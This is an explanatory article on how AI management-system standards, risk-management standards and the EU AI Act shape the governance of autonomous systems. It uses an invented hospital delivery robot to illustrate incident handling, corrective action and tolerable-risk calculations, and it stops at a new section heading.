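# How management-system, risk-management and fail-safe standards govern autonomous systems

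## What standards are, who writes them and what they add to principles

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse robots and software agents that book travel or change computer code, though they differ in how much they decide for themselves. Many use artificial intelligence (AI), but not every AI system is autonomous. For example, a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor does not act on its own. Besides the law, people who want autonomous systems to behave well can use published principles, which state values or aims, and technical standards, which specify in much more detail what an organisation has to do or what a product has to withstand.

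### What principles leave open

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has produced a widely adopted set of AI principles. Ministers adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in May of that year and revised it in 2023 and 2024. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed AI principles drawn from it, and by May 2024 the Recommendation had 47 adherents, including the European Union (OECD, 2024).

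Two of the five principles in the OECD's recommendation on AI bear directly on autonomous systems. Under the safety principle, AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm". Under the accountability principle, those who build and run a system should answer for its proper functioning, keep its decisions traceable and manage risk systematically in every phase of its life. The recommendation is not legally binding, though the OECD expects adherents to do their best to follow it. It includes no measure of what is unreasonable or undue, which is understandable in a document meant for dozens of governments and every sector of the economy. The OECD evidently expected others to fill in the detail, since it also asked governments to promote global technical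 standards for trustworthy AI.

An invented example shows how much a principle can leave unspecified. A hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to the wards. The robot weighs 80 kg when loaded, moves at up to 1 metre per second and makes 60 trips a day. It chooses its own route and speed along corridors it shares with patients, some of whom are unsteady on their feet. The hospital board has adopted only one principle for the robot, that it must be "safe and under human control".

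A nurse who finds the robot blocking an emergency trolley cannot tell from the board's sentence whether she may stop it, or how. The engineer who maintains it does not know how quickly it has to halt when a patient steps out of a doorway, or what it should do when it loses its wireless connection. If it knocks someone over, the hospital still has to work out who investigates and who may put it back into service. Governing the robot by the board's sentence alone would be a principle-only approach, which relies on published values or aims and has no requirements that an outsider, such as an inspector, can check.

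### Requirements and guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, publish many of the standards relevant to autonomous systems. Their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

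In a standard, "shall" introduces a requirement, which is an objectively verifiable criterion that an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" introduces a recommendation, which suggests one suitable course of action without ruling out others. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the standard, such as national law.

ISO/IEC tell drafters to include only requirements that someone can verify, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. The rule would also exclude "safe and under human control". They also prefer requirements about performance to requirements about design. In their example, a standard for a table would state the load and stability tests that the table has to pass rather than require four wooden legs. For the hospital robot, a design requirement might be that it shall carry two laser scanners. A performance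 requirement might be that, at full load and full speed, it shall stop without contact when an adult-sized dummy appears 1.5 metres ahead (an illustrative distance). The performance requirement lets the manufacturer use cameras instead, and anyone can check the result with a dummy and a tape measure.

ISO/IEC partly acknowledge the limits of such tests. The tests can be long and expensive, and drafters can accidentally leave out an important feature. The rules also forbid drafters to specify a product's reliability or lifetime if no known test could verify the claim in a reasonably short time. That restriction is awkward for autonomous systems, whose worst failures may be rare. If a software fault made the robot ignore a patient once in a million trips, a few hundred runs at a dummy would almost certainly miss the fault. At 60 trips a day, the robot would need more than 45 years to complete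 a million trips.

Where a test of the finished article cannot settle the matter, inspectors can look at how people made it. ISO/IEC accept this for pressure vessels, for example, where an inspection of the manufacturing process may be necessary. Standards therefore differ in what they apply to:

- A product standard applies to the thing itself. The first standard from the American safety body UL, in 1903, was for tin-clad fire doors.
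- A process standard applies to an activity, such as managing risk, handling data or testing software.
- An organisational standard applies to the company, hospital or agency. The main type is the management-system standard, which contains requirements for how an organisation sets policy, assigns duties, keeps records, checks itself and corrects faults. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI.

These standards cannot replace one another, because a hospital could meet every requirement of an organisational standard and still own a robot that brakes too late.

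Some standards, such as ISO 26000 on social responsibility, contain only guidance. ANSI's *It's Crystal Clear* (2010) reports that the international association of accreditation bodies resolved in November 2010 that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000, because the standard's own text rules certification out. ISO and IEC also publish Technical Specifications, for subjects that are still developing or lack enough support for a full standard, and Technical Reports, which may contain neither requirements nor recommendations. The "ISO" on a cover therefore doesn't show which kind of document it is. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a series of Technical Specifications on AI and functional safety, is clearly relevant to autonomous systems. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when needed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization*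 (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the series as still under development in July 2026.

### Who writes standards, and how they adopt them

The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, ISO covers most other sectors, and they share information technology, including AI. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, says SC 42 first met in April 2018. ANSI runs SC 42's secretariat. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 documents and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité. ISO lists formal links from SC 42 to the committees for robotics and machinery safety, and to the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation.

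Under the procedural rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal for a new ISO or IEC standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and at least four or five participating members, depending on the size of the committee, must supply experts. These experts, acting in a personal capacity, write a working draft. The committee then circulates drafts for comment until its chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition, on substantial issues, from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and an objector has a right to a hearing but no veto.

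Next, all national bodies vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks. Unless it passes with no technical changes, they then vote on a final draft over six weeks. To pass in either vote, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes to be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast to be against. The second threshold can be harder to meet. If only participating members voted, a result of twenty to ten would meet the first threshold but not the second. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count.

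The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, opens its ballots to individuals or to entities such as companies, depending on the project, rather than voting by country. To prevent capture by one side, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* limits any single interest category, such as producers or users, to one-third of the balloting group. At least three-quarters of the group must return a ballot, and at least three-quarters of the votes for or against must be in favor, not counting negative votes without comments. Standards developed this way include IEEE 7001, which sets measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems.

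Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart), which bring together national bodies from 34 countries. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards* explains that once they accept a project, members suspend national work on the same subject. Anyone with an interest may then comment in a public enquiry, after which members cast weighted votes. The weights are based on population, according to *How we work* by CEN/TC 278, the committee for intelligent transport. Members must adopt the published standard nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard, which makes a European standard considerably harder to ignore than an international one.

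CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The European Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, to support the EU's AI Act. For work that the Commission requests, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* requires votes to be counted twice, once for all members and once for a subset of them. If the two results still differ after discussion, the subset's result prevails. CEN and CENELEC introduced the second count to comply with a 2022 EU regulation.

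Drafting has run late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed urgent AI texts to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, in which case comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. The first standard supporting the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

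UL began in 1894 as Underwriters Laboratories. Since 2022 it has consisted of three independent organisations, including UL Standards & Engagement, which writes standards, and UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. UL Standards & Engagement's *Safety Standards* explains that anyone may propose or comment on a text, but only members of the technical committee vote. UL Standards & Engagement's procedures (2025) follow ANSI's due-process rules for American national standards.

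Most participants enter this system through a national body. Luxembourg's AI committee, for instance, lets its 28 delegates work on both SC 42 and JTC 21 texts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, and CEPA, a policy research centre, notes that it has no official certification comparable to the one for ISO/IEC 42001.

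### Who checks, and the words they use

ISO does not inspect or certify anyone, although companies often advertise themselves as "ISO certified". It also does not let others use its logo in connection with certification. Certification is an outside body's written statement that a product, service or system meets specified requirements. Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* assigns accreditation to national accreditation bodies. Accreditation is not compulsory, so a certificate may come from an unaccredited body.

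In safety work, harm is injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the hospital, the loaded robot moving among patients is a hazard and a broken hip is a harm. A medicine delivered to the wrong ward is also a hazard, which collision sensors will not detect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A case built for daytime corridors with staff nearby would not cover an unstaffed ward at night.

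### Three layers of standards

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, argue that texts such as the AI Act and NIST's framework lack the procedural detail needed for consistent implementation. They propose a chain that runs from law through standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools to certification. Standards are a single link in this chain, but for autonomous systems it helps to divide them further, because the hospital's unanswered questions differ in kind.

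Organisational standards cover who is responsible for the robot, who may stop it, who keeps the incident log and who acts on it. Risk-management standards provide a method for finding hazards, estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, and deciding which risks to reduce and which to accept. Engineering standards govern the machine, particularly whether it is fail-safe, meaning that a failure leaves it in a state that does no unacceptable harm.

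These standards can be used in layers, with each supplying something that the one above leaves open. The hospital can make a named manager responsible for the robot's risks, but she still needs a method for judging them. Using that method, she may conclude that the robot has to stop for patients even when a sensor fails. Engineers then have to design a braking system that can do this.

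## How management-system standards organise a company's duties

A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its work. Every hospital and robot manufacturer has one in some form, though much of it may be unwritten habit. Two of the best-known standards that set requirements for management systems are ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets them for AI. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it, including both a hospital and the company that built its delivery robot.

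### The cycle and the shared clauses

Management-system standards follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. An organisation sets its goals and identifies what could go wrong, carries out the plan, compares the results with it, and then removes the causes of any shortfall. It uses what it learns in the next plan. The hospital, for example, might plan which corridors the robot may use and how much room it must leave for patients. Staff then run the robot under those rules. After a few months, someone compares the robot's logs and the wards' complaints with the rules, and the hospital changes the route, the software or the rules.

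ISO also gives these standards a shared format, the harmonised structure, with identical clause numbers, titles and core definitions and much identical text. Clauses 1 to 3 cover scope, references and terms. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, on context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. iTeh Standards' *Quality management systems* shows the same seven headings in the final draft of ISO 9001's 2026 edition. In the plan-do-check-act cycle, planning falls mostly in clauses 4 to 6, doing in 7 and 8, checking in 9 and acting in 10.

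Because management-system standards share a common structure, a hospital that already runs a quality system under ISO 9001 can extend its existing document control, internal audits and management meetings to AI, and does not need a second set.

### ISO/IEC 42001 from context to improvement

Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, requires an organisation to identify the internal and external issues that affect its management of AI, such as legal prohibitions and its own contracts. It must also determine whether climate change is relevant, a requirement that ISO has added to its management standards generally and that applies only loosely to a delivery robot. The organisation must then determine its own role towards each AI system. The hospital is a customer and user of the robot, while the manufacturer is its developer and provider. The organisation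 also identifies the interested parties, who include anyone its decisions affect, and chooses which of their requirements the management system will address. Finally, it records the management system's scope, meaning the activities and parts of the organisation it covers.

Clause 5 makes top management responsible for an AI policy, for resources and for assigning roles. The policy has to suit the organisation's purpose and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Top management must also assign responsibility for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting on its performance. The clause does not mention stopping a machine. Its more general duty to assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles, and to tell people about them, would cover the hospital's decision on whether a nurse may stop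 the robot.

Clause 6, on planning, is the longest part of the main text. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses its AI risks and decides how to treat them. It also assesses the effects of its AI systems on people, sets objectives and plans changes to the management system.

Clause 7, on support, covers resources, competence, awareness, communication and documents. The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results, so a signed training sheet would be weak evidence that a porter can restart the robot safely. Documents may take any format, and they include work instructions and records of what happened.

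Clause 6 requires the organisation to define how it will do risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, and clause 8 requires it to carry them out. Separating these duties lets an auditor distinguish a hospital that has no method for assessing the robot from one that has a good method but didn't use it before the robot arrived.

Clause 9 requires the organisation to monitor and measure its performance, audit itself and hold management reviews. The standard defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the criteria are met. An internal auditor can be an employee or a hired outsider, but a manager who checks her own department would probably not count as independent. Clause 10 covers continual improvement and nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The organisation has to deal with each failure and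 then consider corrective action, which removes the cause so that the failure does not recur.

### Two assessments, and the choice of controls

The risk assessment and the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 overlap, and newcomers easily confuse them. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's AI objectives, and the organisation must identify the risks that help or hinder them. It must then estimate the consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and their realistic likelihood where applicable. It compares the result with its criteria. The method must allow repeated assessments to give consistent and comparable results.

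An impact assessment is a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing the effects of an AI system on individuals, groups and societies. If the hospital's objective for the robot is punctual delivery, its risk assessment will readily identify flat batteries and blocked lifts. An impact assessment should identify problems that need not delay deliveries, such as a blind visitor who cannot tell which way the robot will turn, or a patient who stays in bed because the corridor frightens her. The organisation can use these findings in the risk assessment when it estimates consequences. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detail on how to carry out impact assessments.

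After assessing its risks, the organisation selects controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. A control can be a device, a rule, a training course or a contract term. According to a note in the standard, controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 reference controls under nine objectives in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. They cover AI policy, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B explains how to implement the controls, and Annex C describes sources of risk such as model drift, in which a system performs worse as conditions diverge from those it was trained on.

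Annex A forms part of the standard's requirements, but an organisation does not have to apply all 38 controls. It decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with the annex to check that it has missed none it needs. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, with the reasons for including or excluding each control. The hospital trains no models, so it could reasonably exclude controls on preparing training data. Excluding the supplier controls would be much harder to justify, since it depends on the manufacturer for every software update. It could also add its own control, such as a stop button that any member of staff may press. A designated manager must then approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

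The statement of applicability is probably the most useful document for an outsider. It shows what the organisation chose to leave out and why, and an auditor can challenge each reason.

### What EN 18286 changes

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system and lists what it must contain. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as AI for hiring or critical infrastructure. According to adamleonsmith's newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the existing AI management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fully align with the final Act. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists it as a harmonised standard in force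 since 14 October 2026.

The two standards use the word "quality" differently. ISO 9001's concept of quality includes customers' expectations. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), quality means characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, a robot that satisfies its customer but breaks the law is not a quality product. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) described a later text in July 2026 that keeps the definition. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification.

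The draft EN 18286 also replaces the broad definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001 with a narrower one, the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a missed business opportunity can be a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the draft.

The two standards also differ in scope. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets the boundary of its management system around its own activities, whereas a provider under EN 18286 starts from a defined set of AI systems and must keep evidence for each. Naderi and colleagues call the standards "same family, different object". They judge that the two overlap a lot on leadership, planning, support and review, and least on controls for individual products. The table follows the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 and uses the clause numbers of the 2025 draft of EN 18286.

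| ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft EN 18286 | Where the draft parts from ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | 4 Quality management system | Requires a written strategy for complying with the law, including how each AI system will meet the Act's essential requirements |
| 5 Leadership | 5 Management responsibility | Gives a specific role the task of overseeing risk management and the approval of risk controls |
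| 6 Planning | 6 Planning, and 8.1 | Separates risks to the working of the quality system (clause 6) from risks that an AI system creates (8.1) |
| 7 Support | 7 Support | Adds procedures for communicating with authorities, and a duty to inform deployers and others of nonconformities |
| 8 Operation | 8 Product realisation, and 9 Operation and control | Adds duties for each AI system from design to the end of its use |
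| 9 Performance evaluation | 10 Performance evaluation | Requires an extra review if a serious incident exposes a weakness in the system, but has no separate clause on internal audit |
| 10 Improvement | 9.6 Nonconformities, and 10.3 | Keeps the ISO/IEC 42001 procedure for corrective action with small changes |

Most of the new material is in Clauses 8 and 9. During design, a provider must translate the law into requirements for each AI system. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, free of conflicts and possible to verify or validate. The provider's test plans must cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and set numerical limits or other verifiable criteria for passing. The provider must complete validation, which checks that the system suits its intended purpose, before the system goes on the market.

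The rules on suppliers cover parts, data, and services such as labelling or model training. The provider needs written criteria for choosing suppliers, must monitor and re-evaluate those suppliers, and remains responsible for any work it outsources. For example, a robot's manufacturer could not answer a complaint about its navigation by blaming the firm that wrote the mapping software.

An AI system can change after sale through an update or its own learning, so the provider reviews both planned and unintended changes for new risks. In particular, it must check for substantial modifications, which are changes that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider can document some changes in advance by describing the expected change, the test data and acceptance limits, the update procedure and the combined effect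 of several such changes. This allows a manufacturer to sell a robot that keeps learning without treating each adjustment as unforeseen, but only within limits that it tested beforehand.

The provider must run post-market monitoring for as long as the system is in use. It collects logs, complaints and reports from deployers (the organisations that use the system) and acts on risks that its earlier analysis missed. If the provider cannot observe the system directly and the risk makes monitoring necessary, its instructions must include suitable monitoring for the deployer to carry out.

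A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities immediately once it finds a causal link with its AI system, or thinks one reasonably plausible. A serious incident is a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The draft allows at most two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. ISO/IEC 42001 contains nothing comparable, according to Naderi and colleagues.

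These details come from the draft, and the published text differs in places. The clauses on suppliers, changes and post-market monitoring, numbered 9.2 to 9.4 in the draft, are now 9.3 to 9.5. The draft addressed organisations that provide AI systems. According to the Estonian standards body EVS (2026), the published version adds that it is primarily for those placing high-risk systems on the market or putting them into service.

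### A near-miss in the corridor

Suppose the hospital follows ISO/IEC 42001 and the robot's manufacturer follows EN 18286. The manufacturer updates the navigation software. Nobody is hurt in the following week, but two nurses on different wards report that the robot has passed much closer to patients than it used to.

The hospital's robot manager first enters each report in the incident log, with the time, the place, the software version and what the nurse saw. The nurses need to know where to report and to trust that they will not suffer for it. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 includes a process for reporting concerns, and the draft of EN 18286 adapts it with options for anonymity and protection from reprisals.

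The manager now has to decide whether a nonconformity has occurred. The hospital had set a minimum distance between the robot and patients, and the robot failed to meet that requirement, so she opens a nonconformity record. If the hospital had said only that the robot should be safe, she would have had two nurses' concerns but no specific requirement to assess the robot against. She confines the robot to service corridors, records this as the immediate response, and tells the manufacturer.

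No one died or was seriously harmed, so the manufacturer does not have to file a serious-incident report. It records the hospital's message as a complaint under post-market monitoring and retrieves the robot's logs for the trips in question. Because the manufacturer can trace each robot's software version, its engineers can compare trips before and after the update. They find that the new software makes the robots leave less space around people to avoid waiting in busy corridors.

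That explains the robot's behaviour but not why testing missed the fault. The engineers find that the release tests used dummies standing against a wall and none that moved slowly down the middle of a corridor. They also have to establish how far the problem extends, so they check which other hospitals have installed the update and whether any other product shares the software. The cause analysis records both causes and the affected customers.

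The manufacturer withdraws the update, which fixes the immediate problem. Corrective action must also close the gap in the tests, which would otherwise let a similar fault through again. The manufacturer adds slow-moving dummies to its release tests and makes a named engineer responsible for keeping the test scenarios in line with customer complaints. Later it must check whether these measures worked. The draft of EN 18286 takes its wording on records of this process directly from ISO/IEC 42001. The evidence must show the nature of the nonconformity, what the organisation did about it and the results of any corrective action.

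The repaired software could introduce new faults, so it goes through change control. Before release, the manufacturer reviews the new version for risks, tests it against the old and new scenarios, and updates the technical documentation. Its change record links the version number to the review, the test results and the approval. The hospital tries the new version on one ward before the others, tells the nurses what has changed, and records who allowed the robot back among patients.

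Some weeks later, both organisations discuss the case in their management reviews. The hospital's managers learn that the original update installed itself overnight without anyone there agreeing to it. They decide that future updates will need the robot manager's approval, and they record in the minutes the decision, who will carry it out and by when. The manufacturer's managers ask whether commercial pressure for faster deliveries had displaced safety in the design objectives, and they record a change to those objectives in the minutes.

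An inspector who arrives a year later can use the records to trace a nurse's complaint to a new test in the manufacturer's laboratory, or to trace the test back to the complaint. If a record is missing, she knows which step to ask about.

### When the targets are weak

Much in that story depended on the hospital having set a minimum distance. ISO/IEC 42001 neither required a minimum distance nor specified one. The organisation writes its own AI policy, objectives and risk criteria, and selects its own controls. It also sets the scope of its management system. If that scope covers only part of a larger body, the standard defines only that part as "the organization" and only the people who run it as "top management". A hospital could therefore have an exemplary management system that covers its appointment software but not the robot.

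Even with the robot in scope, the hospital could make punctual delivery its main objective, set criteria under which near-misses without injury are acceptable, and record each one. Its system could then conform to the standard even if patients still had to jump out of the robot's way. Dhiman points out more generally that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves context, contract or law to define which risks are unacceptable. This is partly deliberate, since the same text has to serve a bank, a clinic and a robot manufacturer. Conformity is therefore better evidence that an organisation carries out its decisions than that those decisions are sound.

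Defenders of the standard can point to the impact assessment, which covers people whom the objectives ignore. If a hospital assesses the robot's effects honestly, it will have written evidence that the robot frightens frail patients, and its managers will find it awkward to sign off on that risk. But the standard requires a process and a record without dictating the conclusion, and the people who write the assessment usually work for the organisation that wants the robot.

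An outside auditor can, for example, question a hospital's decision to leave its most dangerous machine out of scope, or an exclusion that the risk assessment does not support. But the auditor judges the hospital against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no minimum distance between a robot and a patient.

The law can impose targets that the organisation did not choose. The AI policy must commit the organisation to meeting applicable requirements, so a hospital cannot ignore its legal duties when it sets its objectives. EN 18286 goes much further by making legal requirements part of what quality means, so a provider subject to weak legal requirements would get much less from it. Naderi and colleagues examined, clause by clause, how the standard would work for providers whose systems are not high-risk, to whom Article 17 does not apply. They judged that about 47% of the standard could be assessed as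 it stands and 37% with reinterpretation, while the remaining 16%, the regulatory core, would lose its content. They warn that a certificate of "quality" is nearly meaningless unless such a provider declares which requirements it is working to.

Even for high-risk systems, the law and EN 18286 do not set a minimum distance for every corridor. The manufacturer must have a risk management system that aims at a high level of protection, but still has to decide on the distance itself.

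## How risk-management standards decide what is acceptable

A delivery robot that stays 1.5 metres from every patient is safer than one that passes within half a metre, but it will wait longer in busy corridors and deliver medicines later. Its manufacturer therefore has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Risk-management standards share most of the steps for deciding this, but they define risk differently, so the same hazard can look trivial under one definition and intolerable under another.

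### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". As in ISO/IEC 42001, the effect may be good or bad, and the objectives belong to whoever is managing the risk.

Product-safety standards and the AI Act instead define risk in terms of possible harm to a person. The Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, combines the probability of harm with its severity, as does the draft of EN 18286.

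As an illustration, suppose a robot with no backup stop would seriously injure someone once every 20 years on average, and the manufacturer would pay €40,000 in compensation each time. The manufacturer's expected cost would be €2,000 a year. If it leased the robot out for €30,000 a year, it could reasonably call the risk to its objectives minor. But a patient receives none of that income, and a broken hip may leave her unable to live alone. With 100 such robots in use, there would be an average of five serious injuries a year.

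ISO 31000 lets a company set objectives that are not financial. If a company made it an objective that no patient suffers a serious injury, the two definitions of risk would lead to similar conclusions. Product-safety standards do not leave that choice to the company. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard usually known as ISO 14971, does not apply to business risk. Its process can also be used for products that some countries do not class as medical devices, which might include a delivery robot.

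### From scope to review

Whichever definition they use, the standards follow roughly the same sequence. The manufacturer first defines the scope, which covers what the system is for, where it will work and who will be near it. The robot's scope might be daytime use in three wards, including foreseeable misuse such as a child riding on it. The manufacturer should also set its criteria for acceptable risk at this stage, so that it isn't tempted to choose them later to fit the results.

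The next step is identification. The draft European standard on AI risk management, EN 18228, places a risk scenario and a hazardous situation between the hazard and the harm. In one scenario, the robot's main controls fail to notice a patient, and the hazardous situation arises when she is in its path. Separating these stages helps engineers see where they could intervene, for instance by keeping patients out of a corridor without improving the controls.

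Analysis estimates the probability and severity of harm. According to a note in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces part of the May 2026 draft, probability includes people's exposure and their chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A patient with a walking frame often can't step aside as a porter can, so the same fault creates a larger risk on a geriatric ward. Evaluation then compares the estimates with the criteria.

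When a risk is too high, Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, starts with eliminating or reducing it through design. Mitigation and control measures come next, for risks that design cannot eliminate, followed by information for the system's users. For the robot, a design change such as halving the top speed from 1 metre per second to 0.5 would cut its energy in a collision from 40 joules to 10, even if its sensors failed. A backup stop is a control measure, while a warning sign is information and depends on people reading it.

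The last step is review. A treatment can create a new hazard, as when a backup stop halts the robot in front of an emergency trolley, and the original estimates may turn out to be wrong. The sequence therefore repeats for as long as the robot is in use.

### Four versions of the method

ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology*, 2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It is for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI, and each can tailor it to its circumstances. It contains only guidance, although Greece's standards body lists it as a European standard.

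NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as Dhiman describes it, has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map establishes the context and identifies risks, Measure assesses them and Manage deals with them. The framework also lists characteristics of trustworthy AI, including safety, privacy and fairness, which can conflict. For example, a second camera might improve safety by helping the robot to see patients, but reduce privacy by recording more of them. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST defines risk as a combination of probability and consequences, as in product safety, but the consequences may be positive, as in ISO 31000. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

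Article 9 of the AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must then reduce these risks until the residual risk, which remains after controls, is acceptable for each hazard and overall. The overall limit matters because small risks add up. A robot with 20 separate hazards, each causing 0.00025 serious injuries a year, would cause 0.005 a year in total, or one injury every two years across 100 robots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

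EN 18228 should eventually give providers a detailed way to meet Article 9. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the European AI committee, JTC 21, had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. The differing definitions of risk may be one reason for separate European work on it, since a method built around an organisation's objectives fits poorly with a law about harm to other people. The draft of EN 18228 excludes risks faced by organisations, although it has an annex on ISO 31000.

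EN 18228 was still a draft in late 2026. JTC 21 finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The public enquiry ran from May to the end of July 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives later dates for the German enquiry, 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

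| Text | Status | What is at risk | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | The organisation's objectives, which may include people's safety | The organisation |
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | People, organisations and the wider environment | The organisation |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems once it applies | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Not stated; in practice the provider, whom authorities can challenge |
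| Draft EN 18228 | Draft of a voluntary standard with requirements | Health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider, using objective criteria that it must set |

### A tolerable limit for the robot

The calculation below uses illustrative figures throughout. The robot's main controls fail to stop for a person 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. Of those failures, 10% would cause a serious injury if nothing else intervened. The unprotected risk is therefore:

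0.5 failures a year × 0.10 = 0.05 serious injuries per robot per year

Suppose that the tolerable limit is 0.00025 serious injuries per robot per year. The manufacturer adds a backup stop, which has to act whenever the main controls fail. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The largest share of demands on which the backup may fail is:

0.00025 ÷ 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 demand in 200

A robot that just meets the limit would seriously injure someone about once in 4,000 years. A hundred such robots would cause about one serious injury every 40 years, compared with five a year if they had no backup.

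The result is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. If 40% of failures on a geriatric ward would cause serious injury, the backup could fail on no more than 1 demand in 800. The calculation also assumes the backup does not fail for the same reasons as the main controls. If both relied on one camera, a dirty lens could disable them together.

Counting injuries would be a poor way to check whether the robots meet the limit. Even if the true rate were ten times the limit, 100 robots would have about a 78% chance of getting through a year without a serious injury. But their main controls should fail about 50 times a year, which is enough to show fairly quickly whether the estimate of 0.5 failures per robot per year is badly wrong. Engineers can test the backup separately. The calculation's greatest practical benefit is probably that it splits a rare injury into more frequent events, so other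 people can check at least some of the numbers.

A limit on the risk from each robot does not limit the total harm. If the manufacturer sold 10,000 robots, all exactly at the limit, it should expect 2.5 serious injuries a year. Someone has to decide whether a product that sells widely should meet a stricter limit than one that sells few units.

### Who may set the limit

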